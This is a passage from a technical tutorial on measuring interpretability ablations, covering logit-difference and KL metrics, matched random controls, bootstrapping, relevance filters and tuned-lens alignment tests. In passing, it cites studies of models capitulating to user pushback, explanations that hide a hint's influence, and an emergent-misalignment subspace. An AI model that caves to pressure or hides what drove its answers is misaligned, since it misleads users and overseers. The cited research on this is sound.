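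Some researchers use the probability itself, which exaggerates effects in the middle of the range. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss parts of a model that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two known attention heads of this kind. When Zhang and Nanda copied activations between prompts that differed in one name, they found both heads using the logit difference but only one using the probability.

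KL divergence compares the two whole distributions. If the intact model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the ablated model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. A change in logit difference can have either sign, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes, so opposite effects on different prompts can cancel when averaged. However, KL divergence doesn't show how the distribution changed, so a large value may come from a shift between "True" and "False" or between "True" and "true".

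Accuracy and the share of flipped answers are the easiest measures to explain, but they discard the most information. Neither changes in the second row of the table, where the probability of "True" falls from 84% to 55%. Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. If an ablation makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, it flips 20 answers but accuracy stays the same. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the model chooses between two names, and the right one leads by 3.5 logits on average, which makes it 33 times as probable. An ablation could remove 80% of that lead and the right name would still be twice as probable as the wrong one. The paper therefore uses the fraction of the logit difference lost as its main measure and reports flips beside it.

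Flips can also occur without ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models factual questions, objected to the answers and recorded whether the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Lowering the numerical precision alone changed 10% to 12% of the labels. They also kept a separate count of cases where a model withdrew its answer without giving another, because combining these with flips could reverse the sign of a comparison.

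The measures can conflict on the same data. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated whole blocks of image classifiers. Several interventions raised the average probability of the right class while lowering accuracy, which they attributed to the interventions changing the model's confidence more than its ranking of the classes. It makes sense to report a logit difference together with KL divergence and flips, and to look at individual prompts when these measures conflict.

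The measured effect also depends on the token at which the researcher reads the output. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, examined the convention of ablating a sparse autoencoder feature at the token where it is most active and reading the KL divergence there. Six autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B shared the same starting weights, so their features corresponded, but in any two of them only 13.9% of features were most active at the same token. When Noël measured each autoencoder at its own tokens, disagreement about individual features made up 7.6% of the variance in the measured effects. With the same tokens for all six, that share was indistinguishable from zero. Researchers comparing two probes should likewise choose the tokens by a rule that doesn't depend on either probe.

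### The normalised drop

A fall in accuracy from 0.98 to 0.70 is more serious if guessing would give 0.50 than if it would give 0.10. The normalised drop, which Jiang uses, takes this into account:

(clean − ablated) / (clean − chance)

If an ablation lowers accuracy from 0.98 to 0.70 and chance is 0.10, it has removed (0.98 − 0.70) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 0.28 / 0.88 = 0.32, or about a third, of the model's accuracy above chance. If chance is 0.50, the same fall gives 0.28 / 0.48 = 0.58. A value of 0 means accuracy did not change, and 1 means it fell to chance. The value is negative if the ablation improves accuracy, and above 1 if it pushes accuracy below chance, which can happen when the ablation reverses a direction instead of removing it.

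A tiny denominator can distort this ratio when the intact model is barely better than chance. A fall from 0.55 to 0.53 on a true-or-false task gives 0.40. Using the wrong value for chance can also distort it, because chance can be higher than one divided by the number of classes. If one of ten classes covers 40% of the examples, a model that has lost all information can still score 0.40 by always choosing that class. Using 0.40 as chance raises the drop in the earlier example from 0.32 to 0.48. Jiang's classes were strongly imbalanced when he labelled tokens in Python code by the number of open brackets. He reported both ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, and the two differed by up to 0.55.

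For logit differences, zero can replace chance as the end of the scale, so the score is the fraction of the logit difference lost. Zhang and Nanda instead use the model's logit difference on the altered prompt as the end of the scale.

### Matching a control to the ablation

A normalised drop of 0.32 may mean that the model relies on the direction, or that almost any interference at that layer harms its performance. In Jiang's transformer for bracket depth, whose layers have 128 dimensions, removing 32 random directions from the first layer eliminated 4% of its accuracy above chance, and removing 100 eliminated 59%. A drop of 0.32 would be notable if removing random directions caused a 4% drop, but not if it caused a 59% drop.

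A matched random control repeats the ablation on random directions that match the probe's in some property, usually the number of directions. To draw a random direction, a researcher fills a vector with independent random numbers from a normal distribution and scales it to length one. For a subspace, she draws several and makes them perpendicular to one another.

This control is weak because ablating a random direction removes very little of the activation. In a stream of d dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/d of the activation's squared length. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that its learned direction carried between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of activations, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. Ablating the learned direction therefore removes much more of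 the variance than ablating a random one.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) removed concept directions from 29 models and measured how far apart the concept's two classes remained in the last layer, a measure of the activations, not the output. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio between the two reductions was above 2,500. But the random figure mostly reflects 1/d, where d is the model's width, so doubling the width roughly doubles the ratio, whatever the model does with the concept. Henry relies instead on the finding that, in all 472 cases he compared, removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of ten random directions.

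A control can instead match the size of the edit. It subtracts a vector of the same length as the original edit, but along a random direction r:

h′ = h − α(w·h)r

Suppose an activation in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has length 64. Its component along a random direction is typically about 64/√4,096 = 1. If its component along the probe direction is 10, removing that component fully moves the activation by 10. A control that removes one random direction matches the number of directions removed, but moves the activation by only about 1. A control matched for the size of the change moves it by 10.

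Kousar and Zia applied this idea to whole blocks. They took the change that an ablation makes to the residual stream and shuffled its entries, which preserves its length and the place where it enters. In one model, ablating the most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while ten shuffled versions of the same edit lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Without this control, the block's computation would have seemed the most important, even though an equally large edit with unrelated content did at least as much harm.

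Size-matching also has a weakness, because it adds a new vector to the activation instead of removing part of it and may produce a state the model never encounters. In the first layer of another model, DeiT-Small, the shuffled edits caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia suggest that shuffling can be harsh because it moves large values into entries that are normally small, so they also tried flipping the signs of random entries, which keeps each entry's magnitude the same.

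A control can avoid foreign vectors by ablating a random direction along which activations vary about as much as along the probe direction. If the ablation replaces each component with its mean, the average squared length of the edit equals the variance along the ablated direction, so matching the variance also matches the edit's typical size. Jiang draws 10,000 random directions and keeps the 200 whose variance is closest to the probe's, aiming for a difference of at most 20%. In his bracket-depth transformer, ablating the probe direction lowered accuracy by 64%, while ablating the control directions changed it by 0.0001%. The match may be loose, though, because few random directions vary as much as his probe directions, and he widens the band when fewer than 200 fall within it.

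Other researchers draw the controls from directions along which activations vary a lot. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) samples them according to the measured covariance of real activations. One set of controls in *SteerCheck* (2026) lies in the space spanned by the eight directions of greatest variance. Another is built like a class-mean direction, by averaging the differences between paired examples, but with the sign of each difference reversed at random. Such controls may overlap with the concept or with others the model needs, so they make the test stricter. If ablating a probe direction does more damage than ablating these controls, the direction matters for some reason beyond the amount of variance it carries.

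A study can use more than one kind of control. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated the autoencoder features that a model activates both when it answers directly and when it reasons first. This lowered the answer's probability almost as much as ablating the most active features did. Ablating the same number of other features, or a set matched for edit length, did not lower it by much.

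A researcher can test the fitting procedure, which random directions do not test, by training a probe on shuffled labels and ablating its direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. For probing, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects.

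### z-scores and the number of draws

With a set of controls, the researcher can express the probe's result as a z-score:

z = (probe result − mean of controls) / (standard deviation of controls)

If ablating the probe direction gives a normalised drop of 0.32, and the controls average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03, then z is (0.32 − 0.04) / 0.03 = 9.3. If the standard deviation were 0.15, z would be only 1.9.

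A z-score measures how unusual the probe's effect is, not its size. If the controls hardly affect the model, a trivial effect can have a very large z-score. In eight of Henry's 472 cases, the controls' effects had no measurable spread, so z was infinite. A z-score is also hard to interpret when a few controls do far more damage than the rest, because the controls' effects are then not normally distributed.

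Counting controls avoids that assumption. If k of N controls do at least as much damage as the probe direction, the p-value is (k + 1) / (N + 1). With ten controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even a very strong effect can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With 1,000 controls, the smallest is about 0.001.

A control based on a single random draw can mislead. In the largest model that Kousar and Zia tested, three blocks appeared to do 0.12 to 0.14 points more damage than one shuffled edit, but with ten shuffles the differences shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a control on random attention heads with eight more draws and found a standard deviation of 0.40 points in OLMo 1B and 3.49 points in OLMoE 1B-7B. Only the repetition showed that one draw would have been adequate for the first model but not for the second. *Emergent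 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a random subspace had 0.7% of the effect of the subspace under study, but it tested only one random subspace, in three training runs.

A researcher who tests many layers and reports the strongest result needs a stricter comparison, because the largest of 30 random effects is larger than a typical one. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted directions at up to 1,920 attention heads, so they recorded the best score over all heads in each of 200 runs with shuffled labels. A head fitted with the real labels had to score above the 95th percentile of those maxima.

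### A worked case: attention heads in GPT-2 small

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how these choices affect a result. It tests GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. In the main task, the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. The comparison task is simple sums.

Huang began with existing code that turned out to ablate heads in the wrong place. Each layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side in one vector, and a matrix then mixes them before they enter the residual stream. The code zeroed one head's slice of the vector after the mixing, when every entry could already contain contributions from all 12 heads. After Huang moved the ablation to before the mixing, the heads' effects had almost no correlation with the earlier ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most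 important heads did not overlap.

Huang used log-probability because accuracy was a poor measure for both tasks. The model got 0% of the sums right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, or a typical probability of 0.44. That probability could fall considerably before another word became more likely than the right one and accuracy dropped.

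Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and measured them on another 100, so that the heads weren't tested on the prompts used to select them. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, with 90% of the sets between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412, so p is 0.001 against each control. Counting sets this way is safer than using a z-score because the range of the first 1,000 sets is not symmetric around their average. Assuming a normal distribution would give those sets a standard deviation of about 0.044 and the chosen heads a z-score near 8.6.

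Huang also ranked all 144 heads by their effects on each half of the prompts, and the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.974. The ranking therefore hardly depends on which prompts of this type the experimenter uses. This tests only reliability, since a wrongly placed ablation could give an equally stable ranking. The correlation also doesn't show that the heads specialise in copying. Their effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on sums, but random sets matched that gap often enough to give p = 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the gap fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the same comparison gave p = 0.001.

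Most of this carries over to probe directions. A probe direction lies in the residual stream itself, so Huang's error cannot occur, but an ablation can still act on the wrong vector. One can check this directly by reading back the edited activation and confirming that its component along w has shrunk by the intended fraction and that the rest has not changed. The ablation should be scored on prompts that were not used to fit the probe or choose its layer.

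The controls carry over less well from heads to directions. Every head is a working part of the model, whereas a random direction may contain almost nothing, so beating random heads is harder than beating random directions. Also, because there are only 144 heads, Huang could measure each one once and build 1,000 control sets from the results, but each new random direction requires another run of the model.

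### Uncertainty over inputs, seeds and probe fits

Researchers usually estimate uncertainty over inputs by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of test prompts from the original set, with replacement, and recompute the score. They repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as a 95% confidence interval. Each repetition should use the same prompts for the intact, ablated and control runs, because much of the variation between prompts then cancels out.

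If several prompts come from one question, the researcher has to resample whole questions, or the interval will be too narrow. Aamir and Bin Adil resampled this way when they ablated the direction that separates answers a model gives up from answers it keeps. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation reduced reversals of correct answers by 4.8 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 to 8.3. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reduction was 2.1 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 5.9. They read the second result as no effect, but its interval includes the 4.8-point reduction found in the larger model, so the data cannot rule out an equal effect.

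A claim that an ablation does nothing needs an equivalence test, which requires the whole interval for the effect to lie within a margin fixed beforehand. Kousar and Zia set this margin at 0.10 points of accuracy. The difference between real and shuffled edits, averaged over the blocks of one model, had a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016, well inside the margin.

Bootstrapping prompts can't show whether another training run would produce a model that uses the direction. When Jiang trained four small Mamba models on parity with different random seeds and removed the subspace that his probes read, the normalised drop averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The drops vary too much for the average to describe any single model well. For a released model with only one set of weights, nobody can measure this variation, and the score applies only to that model.

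The probe is also an estimate. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fits its direction separately on two halves of the data. The two class-mean directions had a cosine of 0.82, while two directions from a regularised regression had a cosine of only 0.29, although the regression directions separated new examples about as well. An ablation score for one of the regression directions could therefore be a poor guide to the score for the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends using at least 100 bootstrap resamples for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, and reporting how the result shifts with the analyst's choices. For a probe, the equivalent is to resample the training examples, refit the probe each time and ablate every resulting direction. Resampling only the test prompts gives an interval for the score of one fixed probe, which doesn't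 cover the score another probe for the same concept would get.

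## Restricting the score to inputs where the ablation matters

If a model uses a direction on only a few inputs, averaging over the whole test set makes a strong effect look weak. Suppose ablating a probe direction lowers the logit difference by 2 on 100 of 1,000 inputs and has no effect on the other 900. The mean drop is 0.2, the same as if the difference fell by 0.2 on every input. But a drop of 2 divides the odds of the model's answer by 7.4, while a drop of 0.2 divides them by only 1.2.

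Experiments on language models have found such uneven effects. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removed the subspace in which a group of attention heads records each token's position. This lowered the log-probability of the next token by 0.0117 on average. The drop was 0.028 for tokens inside a number, 0.016 for tokens that begin a word and 0.002 for punctuation, while tokens that continue a word became slightly more probable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated autoencoder features in GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name. The ablations caused an average loss of 0.67 logits when that name was the right answer, and almost no loss on other prompts.

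### The relevance filter

A relevance filter keeps only the inputs on which the ablation changes the logits by more than a threshold. The researcher then scores the probe on those inputs alone:

1. Run the intact model on every test input x, and record its logit difference, its answer and the probe's reading.
2. Ablate the probe direction and record the new logit difference.
3. Subtract one logit difference from the other to get the change Δ(x).
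4. Keep the inputs for which |Δ(x)| is greater than a threshold τ.
5. Count how often the probe's reading matches the intact model's answer on the inputs kept.

The filter uses the absolute change because ablating a useful direction can move the output either way. If a direction represents truth, ablating it should lower the "True" minus "False" difference on statements the model treats as true and raise it on the others. A filter that kept only inputs where the difference fell would discard those other statements.

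For a linear readout, the change is α(w·h)(u·w), so the filter keeps the inputs on which |w·h| is largest. If the probe's constant term is small, these are also the inputs on which its reading is most confident. Agreement with the model should rise on such inputs, so a fall after filtering is a warning sign. In a real model, selecting confident readings would not replace running the ablation, because the later layers are not linear and may be unaffected by a direction even when the component along it is large.

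### Agreement on relevant inputs

Suppose a probe matches the model's answer on 950 of 1,000 inputs, an overall agreement of 95%. If it matches on only 60 of the 100 inputs that pass the filter, its agreement is 60% where the direction matters and 98.9% (890 of 900) elsewhere. The probe may be reading something that usually accompanies the model's answer, such as the topic of the statement, without capturing what the model does with the direction.

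In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap in a model's predictions about itself. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B how the hint affected its answer. Before training on this task, the model predicted correctly for 96.4% of the answers that the hint left unchanged, but only 10.3% of those it changed. On a test set where hints changed a tenth of the answers, these rates would give an overall accuracy of about 88%.

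Agreement on the filtered inputs needs its own baseline, because the filter can leave one answer far more common than the other. In one of their ablations, Tiwari and colleagues changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" on 86 of 800 statements and from "False" to "True" on only 4. If a filter kept these 90 statements, a probe that always read "True" would agree with the original answers 96% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, which is chance level.

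The filter also shrinks the sample. For 60 matches out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

### Related filters in published work

Researchers have used similar filters to score descriptions of a model's parts and the explanations a model gives for its answers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logits of words the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that ablating the head affected most. That 5% accounted for half of the head's overall benefit to the model, and their description of the head fitted 80% of the sample.

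They then ablated everything in the head except the mechanism they had described. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect across all the text and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where full ablation changed the output most. Unlike the probe in the example above, their description accounted for a larger share of the head's effect where the head mattered more.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) select the token positions where a single weight matters most. They set the weight to zero, measure the KL divergence at every position, and keep the most affected positions that together make up 90% of the total divergence. A language model reads the text around these positions and writes a short Python function that predicts where the weight matters. One such function returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

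To score the function, they ablate the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function is true. Restoring it there must undo at least 75% of the damage to the model's predictions, and restoring it only where the function is false must undo at most 25%. They also reject functions that are true at more than half of all positions, because a function that is always true would undo all the damage without describing anything. A function that is true at random positions scores about as high as the share of positions it covers, so this limit keeps its score to at most about 0.5.

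Studies that test whether models explain their answers honestly select questions by how a hint in the prompt affects the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) keeps the questions where adding a hint changes the model's answer to the hinted one, and measures how often the explanation mentions the hint. *CRoS* (2026) also requires the original answer to be right and the hinted answer to be wrong. Its questions are open-ended, which makes the model less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

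### Selecting on the outcome

A relevance filter selects inputs by the same quantity the researcher wants to measure, so the average effect on those inputs comes out too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025) explains that extreme results are more likely to be selected, even when sampling noise produced them. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) describes the same bias in estimates for the medical treatments with the largest apparent effects and the models with the best benchmark results.

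Suppose an ablation only adds zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the logit difference. A threshold of 1 logit is two standard deviations, so about 5% of inputs pass by chance. Those inputs have a mean absolute change of about 1.2 logits, although the mean change over all inputs is zero.

Noise here means changes that depend on incidental details of an input, such as its wording, and not on the concept. Repeating the run will not expose it, because a model with the same settings computes essentially the same logits each time, so the same inputs pass again.

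Real effects and noise usually occur together. The table below combines the earlier examples. The ablation lowers the logit difference by 2 on 100 inputs, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects all 1,000. The probe agrees with the model on 60% of the 100 inputs affected by the ablation and 98.9% of the other 900.

| Threshold (logits) | Affected inputs kept, of 100 | Other inputs kept, of 900 | Mean absolute change | Probe agreement |
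|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 286 | 1.08 | 89% |
| 1 | 98 | 41 | 1.78 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 84 | 2 | 2.13 | 61% |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 2.40 | 60% |

A low threshold includes so many unaffected inputs that the probe still appears to agree well with the model. Raising the threshold corrects the measured agreement, but it discards half of the affected inputs and overstates the effect on the rest.

Filtering by flipped answers instead of logit changes favors inputs where the model was almost undecided, because those answers flip most easily. A probe is likely to agree with the model less often on such inputs, so low agreement may only show that the model's decisions were close.

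### Guarding against selection bias

The most direct check is to apply the same filter to matched random directions. If a random direction also moves 5% of inputs by more than 1 logit, with a mean change of 1.2, the probe's result is unremarkable. If the probe also agrees with the model as rarely on the inputs that random directions move as on the inputs that its own direction moves, those inputs are probably easy to disturb, and the low agreement has little to do with the probe direction.

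Eftekharizadeh (2026) found in *What Would Falsify It?* that random directions can be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give it, then fitted directions that identified the expert's supposed choice and tested whether they influenced the models' explanations. In one model, the fitted direction had a clearly larger effect than a matched random direction in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. It therefore makes sense to put a scrambled-label direction through the relevance filter as well.

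The researcher should also fix the threshold before seeing the test results. Trying several and reporting the one with the best score adds another round of selection. Eftekharizadeh divides the questions into development, selection and test sets, settles every rule before opening the test set, and analyses it once. For the same reason, the researcher should fix the strength of an intervention in advance rather than raise it until the model's text changes.

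A threshold fixed in advance can differ between models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) scales its thresholds down for Llama-3.2-1B, where effects on the probe are 10 to 20 times smaller than in Gemma-2-2B. Every prompt then passed. Ablating the features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's score for most of the concepts tested but changed none of the model's top predictions. A relevance filter therefore has to measure the change in the model's output, not in the probe's score. Its threshold can be set for each model at the 95th percentile of the output changes caused by ablating random directions on development data.

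A researcher who is selecting parts of the model, as Huang did with attention heads, can easily use separate data for selection and scoring. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of their statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating features important to both the probe and the model flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features important only to the probe and 1.0% for random features. The three groups ranked in the same order without the split.

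Selecting inputs is harder, because ablating the same input twice reproduces the same noise. A researcher can instead use half of the data to learn what kind of input the ablation affects, then score the probe on all inputs of that kind in the other half. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's functions work this way. The two researchers keep the best of 100 candidate functions for each weight, so some will fit the original text by luck. In Pythia-70m, 12.0% of weights had a function that passed on the original text, and 5.0% had one that passed on new text. When they required the average over ten further samples to pass reliably, 0.4% remained. In a model trained with most of its weights at zero, the figures were 37.3%, 35.3% and 15.0%.

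Another option is to write each question in two ways, select inputs using the ablation's effect on one wording, and measure the effect on the other. If the noise in the two wordings is independent, the mean absolute change in the pure-noise example falls from 1.2 to 0.4, the average for all inputs.

Whatever the method, the score should be reported with the share of inputs kept, since perfect agreement on five inputs means little. *Lie to Me* (2026) measures how often models acknowledged a hint that had influenced them, and gives the number of cases beside each rate. The rates ranged from 35.5% of 650 cases for one type of hint to 79.4% of 3,232 for another. The comparison leaves out another type partly because it had influenced only 186 answers.

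Some filters also depend on how the model performs after the ablation. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment on challenged answers, the ablation could change the model's first answer, so they compared only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without it. This makes the two runs comparable, but it excludes questions where the ablation made the first answer wrong. As a control, they ablated a direction that had failed their validation tests.

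### Selecting token positions

In running text, a researcher also has to decide which tokens to ablate and measure, and this choice can affect the result more than the choice of direction. Noël found that autoencoders seldom agree on the token where a feature is most active, and measured how much the choice of token matters. In one of the released autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a typical feature was active at 103 positions in the test text, of which researchers would usually pick just one. Differences between positions within a single feature accounted for 67.4% of the variance in measured effects, while differences between features accounted for 16.9%. The position's place in the text, the strength of the activation and its rank together explained only 0.5% of the variation between positions, so there is no simple correction.

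More test text made the problem worse. As the text grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, the share of features measured at the same token in two of Noël's own autoencoders fell from 18.1% to 10.0%. For released autoencoders, which were trained on far more data, the share was 30% to 48% of matched features. Noël had concluded in an earlier version of the study that causal importance is not a property of a feature at all, but withdrew that claim after measuring all the autoencoders at shared positions.

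Features could be compared at shared positions only if they were active at the same token in all six autoencoders. Only 55% of features qualified in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B, so Noël compared the two ways of choosing positions on the same features. In Gemma-3-1B, using shared positions reduced disagreement between autoencoders about individual features from 11.9% of the variance to 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared positions reduced it only to 6.3%, so part of the improvement came from the rule. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rules gave the same result.

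Some positions also receive much larger edits than others, which can reverse the result of a comparison. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained autoencoder with similarly rare features of an untrained one. The trained features' effect was 0.68 times as large by raw KL divergence, but 1.69 times as large after dividing by the length of the edit, and both differences were statistically significant. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) partly controls for this by choosing random features whose average activation is within a factor of two. A relevance filter that thresholds the raw logit change favours inputs with large edits, so the edit length is worth recording for each input. Noël also advises leaving out special tokens, such as the start-of-text token, because their unusually large activations can dominate an average.

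The effect of an ablation also depends on how well the direction aligns with the output matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. An aligned direction can change the logits without acting through later layers. Noël computes alignment as √(dᵀCd), where d is the feature's direction and C is the covariance matrix of the model's token vectors. This measures how unevenly the direction would move the logits of different tokens.

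Alignment had a rank correlation of 0.375 with the measured effect in a released autoencoder and 0.264 in one that Noël trained, but almost no correlation in the controls. The feature with the largest effect raised the logit of the letter "k", and its effect was 12 times that of the next feature. Only about 20 of the 16,384 features were trivial in this way. In samples of realistic size, the most aligned features mostly represented words, so correcting every effect for alignment would remove meaningful effects. Noël recommends reporting results with and without the correction. Alignment should matter most near the output, where few layers intervene, but the correlation was higher in the earlier layers tested (0.349) than in the later ones (0.088), and this remains unexplained.

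In 46% of Noël's measurements, the ablation raised the probability of the token that the model had originally ranked first, which Noël counts as a negative effect. A filter that kept only drops in probability would have discarded these measurements. Alignment had a rank correlation of 0.232 with the absolute size of the change in probability, but only 0.022 with the signed change.

Different measures of the same ablations also gave different correlations with alignment:

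| Measure of the effect | Rank correlation with alignment |
|---|---|
| KL divergence divided by edit length | 0.328 |
| KL divergence | 0.295 |
| Absolute change in the top token's probability | 0.232 |
| Whether the top token changed | 0.100 |

The first correlation is 3.3 times the last. Noël suggests that measures of size keep growing as an ablation changes the logits more, while a flip counts only once, however large the change. But the top token changed in only 1.7% to 11.0% of measurements, and events this rare weaken a correlation anyway. The data can't separate these explanations, so Noël recommends reporting both kinds of measure. A relevance filter based on logit changes may likewise select different inputs than one based on flipped answers, and a probe's agreement with the model can differ between the two sets.

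## Testing whether the probe and the model respond alike

A probe can agree with a model on every relevant input and still depend on a different part of the activation. A stricter test is to change the activation and measure how much the probe's output and the model's output each change. If both rely on the same information, the two outputs should change together. Response alignment is the degree to which the outputs change together.

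### Four pairs of changes

Suppose a truth probe gives higher scores to statements that look true, and a researcher measures the model's response by its "True" logit minus its "False" logit. She changes the activation along some direction and records how much the probe's score and the logit difference each change.

| Change in probe | Change in model | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | The probe relies on this direction, but the model hardly does |
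| 0.1 | 2 | The model relies on information that the probe misses |
| 2 | 2 | Both rely on the direction, in the same way |
| 2 | −2 | Both rely on the direction, in opposite ways |

The first pair is typical of a probe that reads a by-product, though it can also occur when a later part of the model compensates for the change. In the second pair, the model's answer depends on something the probe doesn't read, so the probe may be wrong whenever the two sources of information disagree.

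The third pair is evidence that the probe and the model rely on the same information, but only for this direction and this input. The equal sizes aren't meaningful, because the scale of a probe's score depends on how it was fitted. In the fourth pair, the direction might lower the probability of an answer that the rest of the model makes too likely. A measure of size alone, such as KL divergence, can't distinguish the fourth pair from the third.

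Averages can hide these differences. If four interventions on one probe produced these four pairs, the cosine between the two lists of changes would be 0.03, about the same as for two unrelated outputs, even though the third pair matches exactly. The pairs are therefore worth plotting as well as averaging.

Ablating the probe's own direction changes the probe's score by construction, so it can't reveal information that the probe misses. To find that information, a researcher has to intervene along other directions, for example by adding many small random vectors δ to the activation. Each vector changes the probe's score by w·δ and a linear readout by u·δ, and the correlation between these changes is the cosine between w and u. In the earlier two-entry example, the correlation would be 0.6 for the readout (1, 0) and zero for (0.8, −0.6). In a real residual stream, a small random vector barely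 changes either output, so published tests start from directions that strongly affect one of the two.

### The tuned lens tests

The test goes back to Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. A lens is a probe that turns an intermediate activation into a probability for every possible next token, so its output has the same form as the model's. The older logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W directly to the activation, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens first transforms the activation:

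lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

For each layer, training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The labels are the model's own predictions, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning things that the model's output doesn't reflect.

Belrose and colleagues first asked whether the directions that matter to the lens also matter to the model. They defined the influence of a direction v on a function f as

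σ(v; f) = average of KL( f(h) ‖ f(h̃) )

where h̃ is the activation after mean ablation along v. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They ran the search on 131,072 tokens, then ablated each direction in the model itself and measured the KL divergence of the model's output.

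At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model, as a pair like (3, 0.1) would indicate. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. Some of the correlation may only reflect how much activations vary along each direction, and a variance-matched control would test this.

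The next step was to test whether the two outputs change in the same way. For each token i, let sᵢ be the change in the log-probability that the lens gives it and rᵢ the change in the log-probability that the model gives it. Let wᵢ be the probability that the intact model gives the token. After subtracting the weighted average from each set of changes, the alignment is

Σ wᵢsᵢrᵢ / ( √(Σ wᵢsᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢrᵢ²) )

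This is a weighted correlation, so it runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the size of the changes. The weights stop thousands of rare tokens from dominating the result. Belrose and colleagues call the formula Aitchison similarity, after a geometry that treats probability distributions as vectors. They call the property it measures stimulus-response alignment, where the stimulus is the change in the lens and the response is the change in the model.

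The table applies the formula to the earlier three-token example, where "True", "False" and a third token have logits of 3, 1 and 0. In every row, the intervention lowers the lens's logit for "True" by 1.

| Change in the model | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Lowers "True" by 3 | 1.00 |
| Raises "False" by 1 | 0.83 |
| Raises the third token by 1 | 0.49 |
| Raises "True" by 1 | −1.00 |

In the third row, the alignment is clearly positive even though the model's output shifts towards a token unrelated to the question. "True" carries 84% of the weight and loses probability in both outputs. Any intervention can therefore produce a positive score just by weakening the model's most likely token. One suitable baseline would pair the lens's response to one intervention with the model's response to another.

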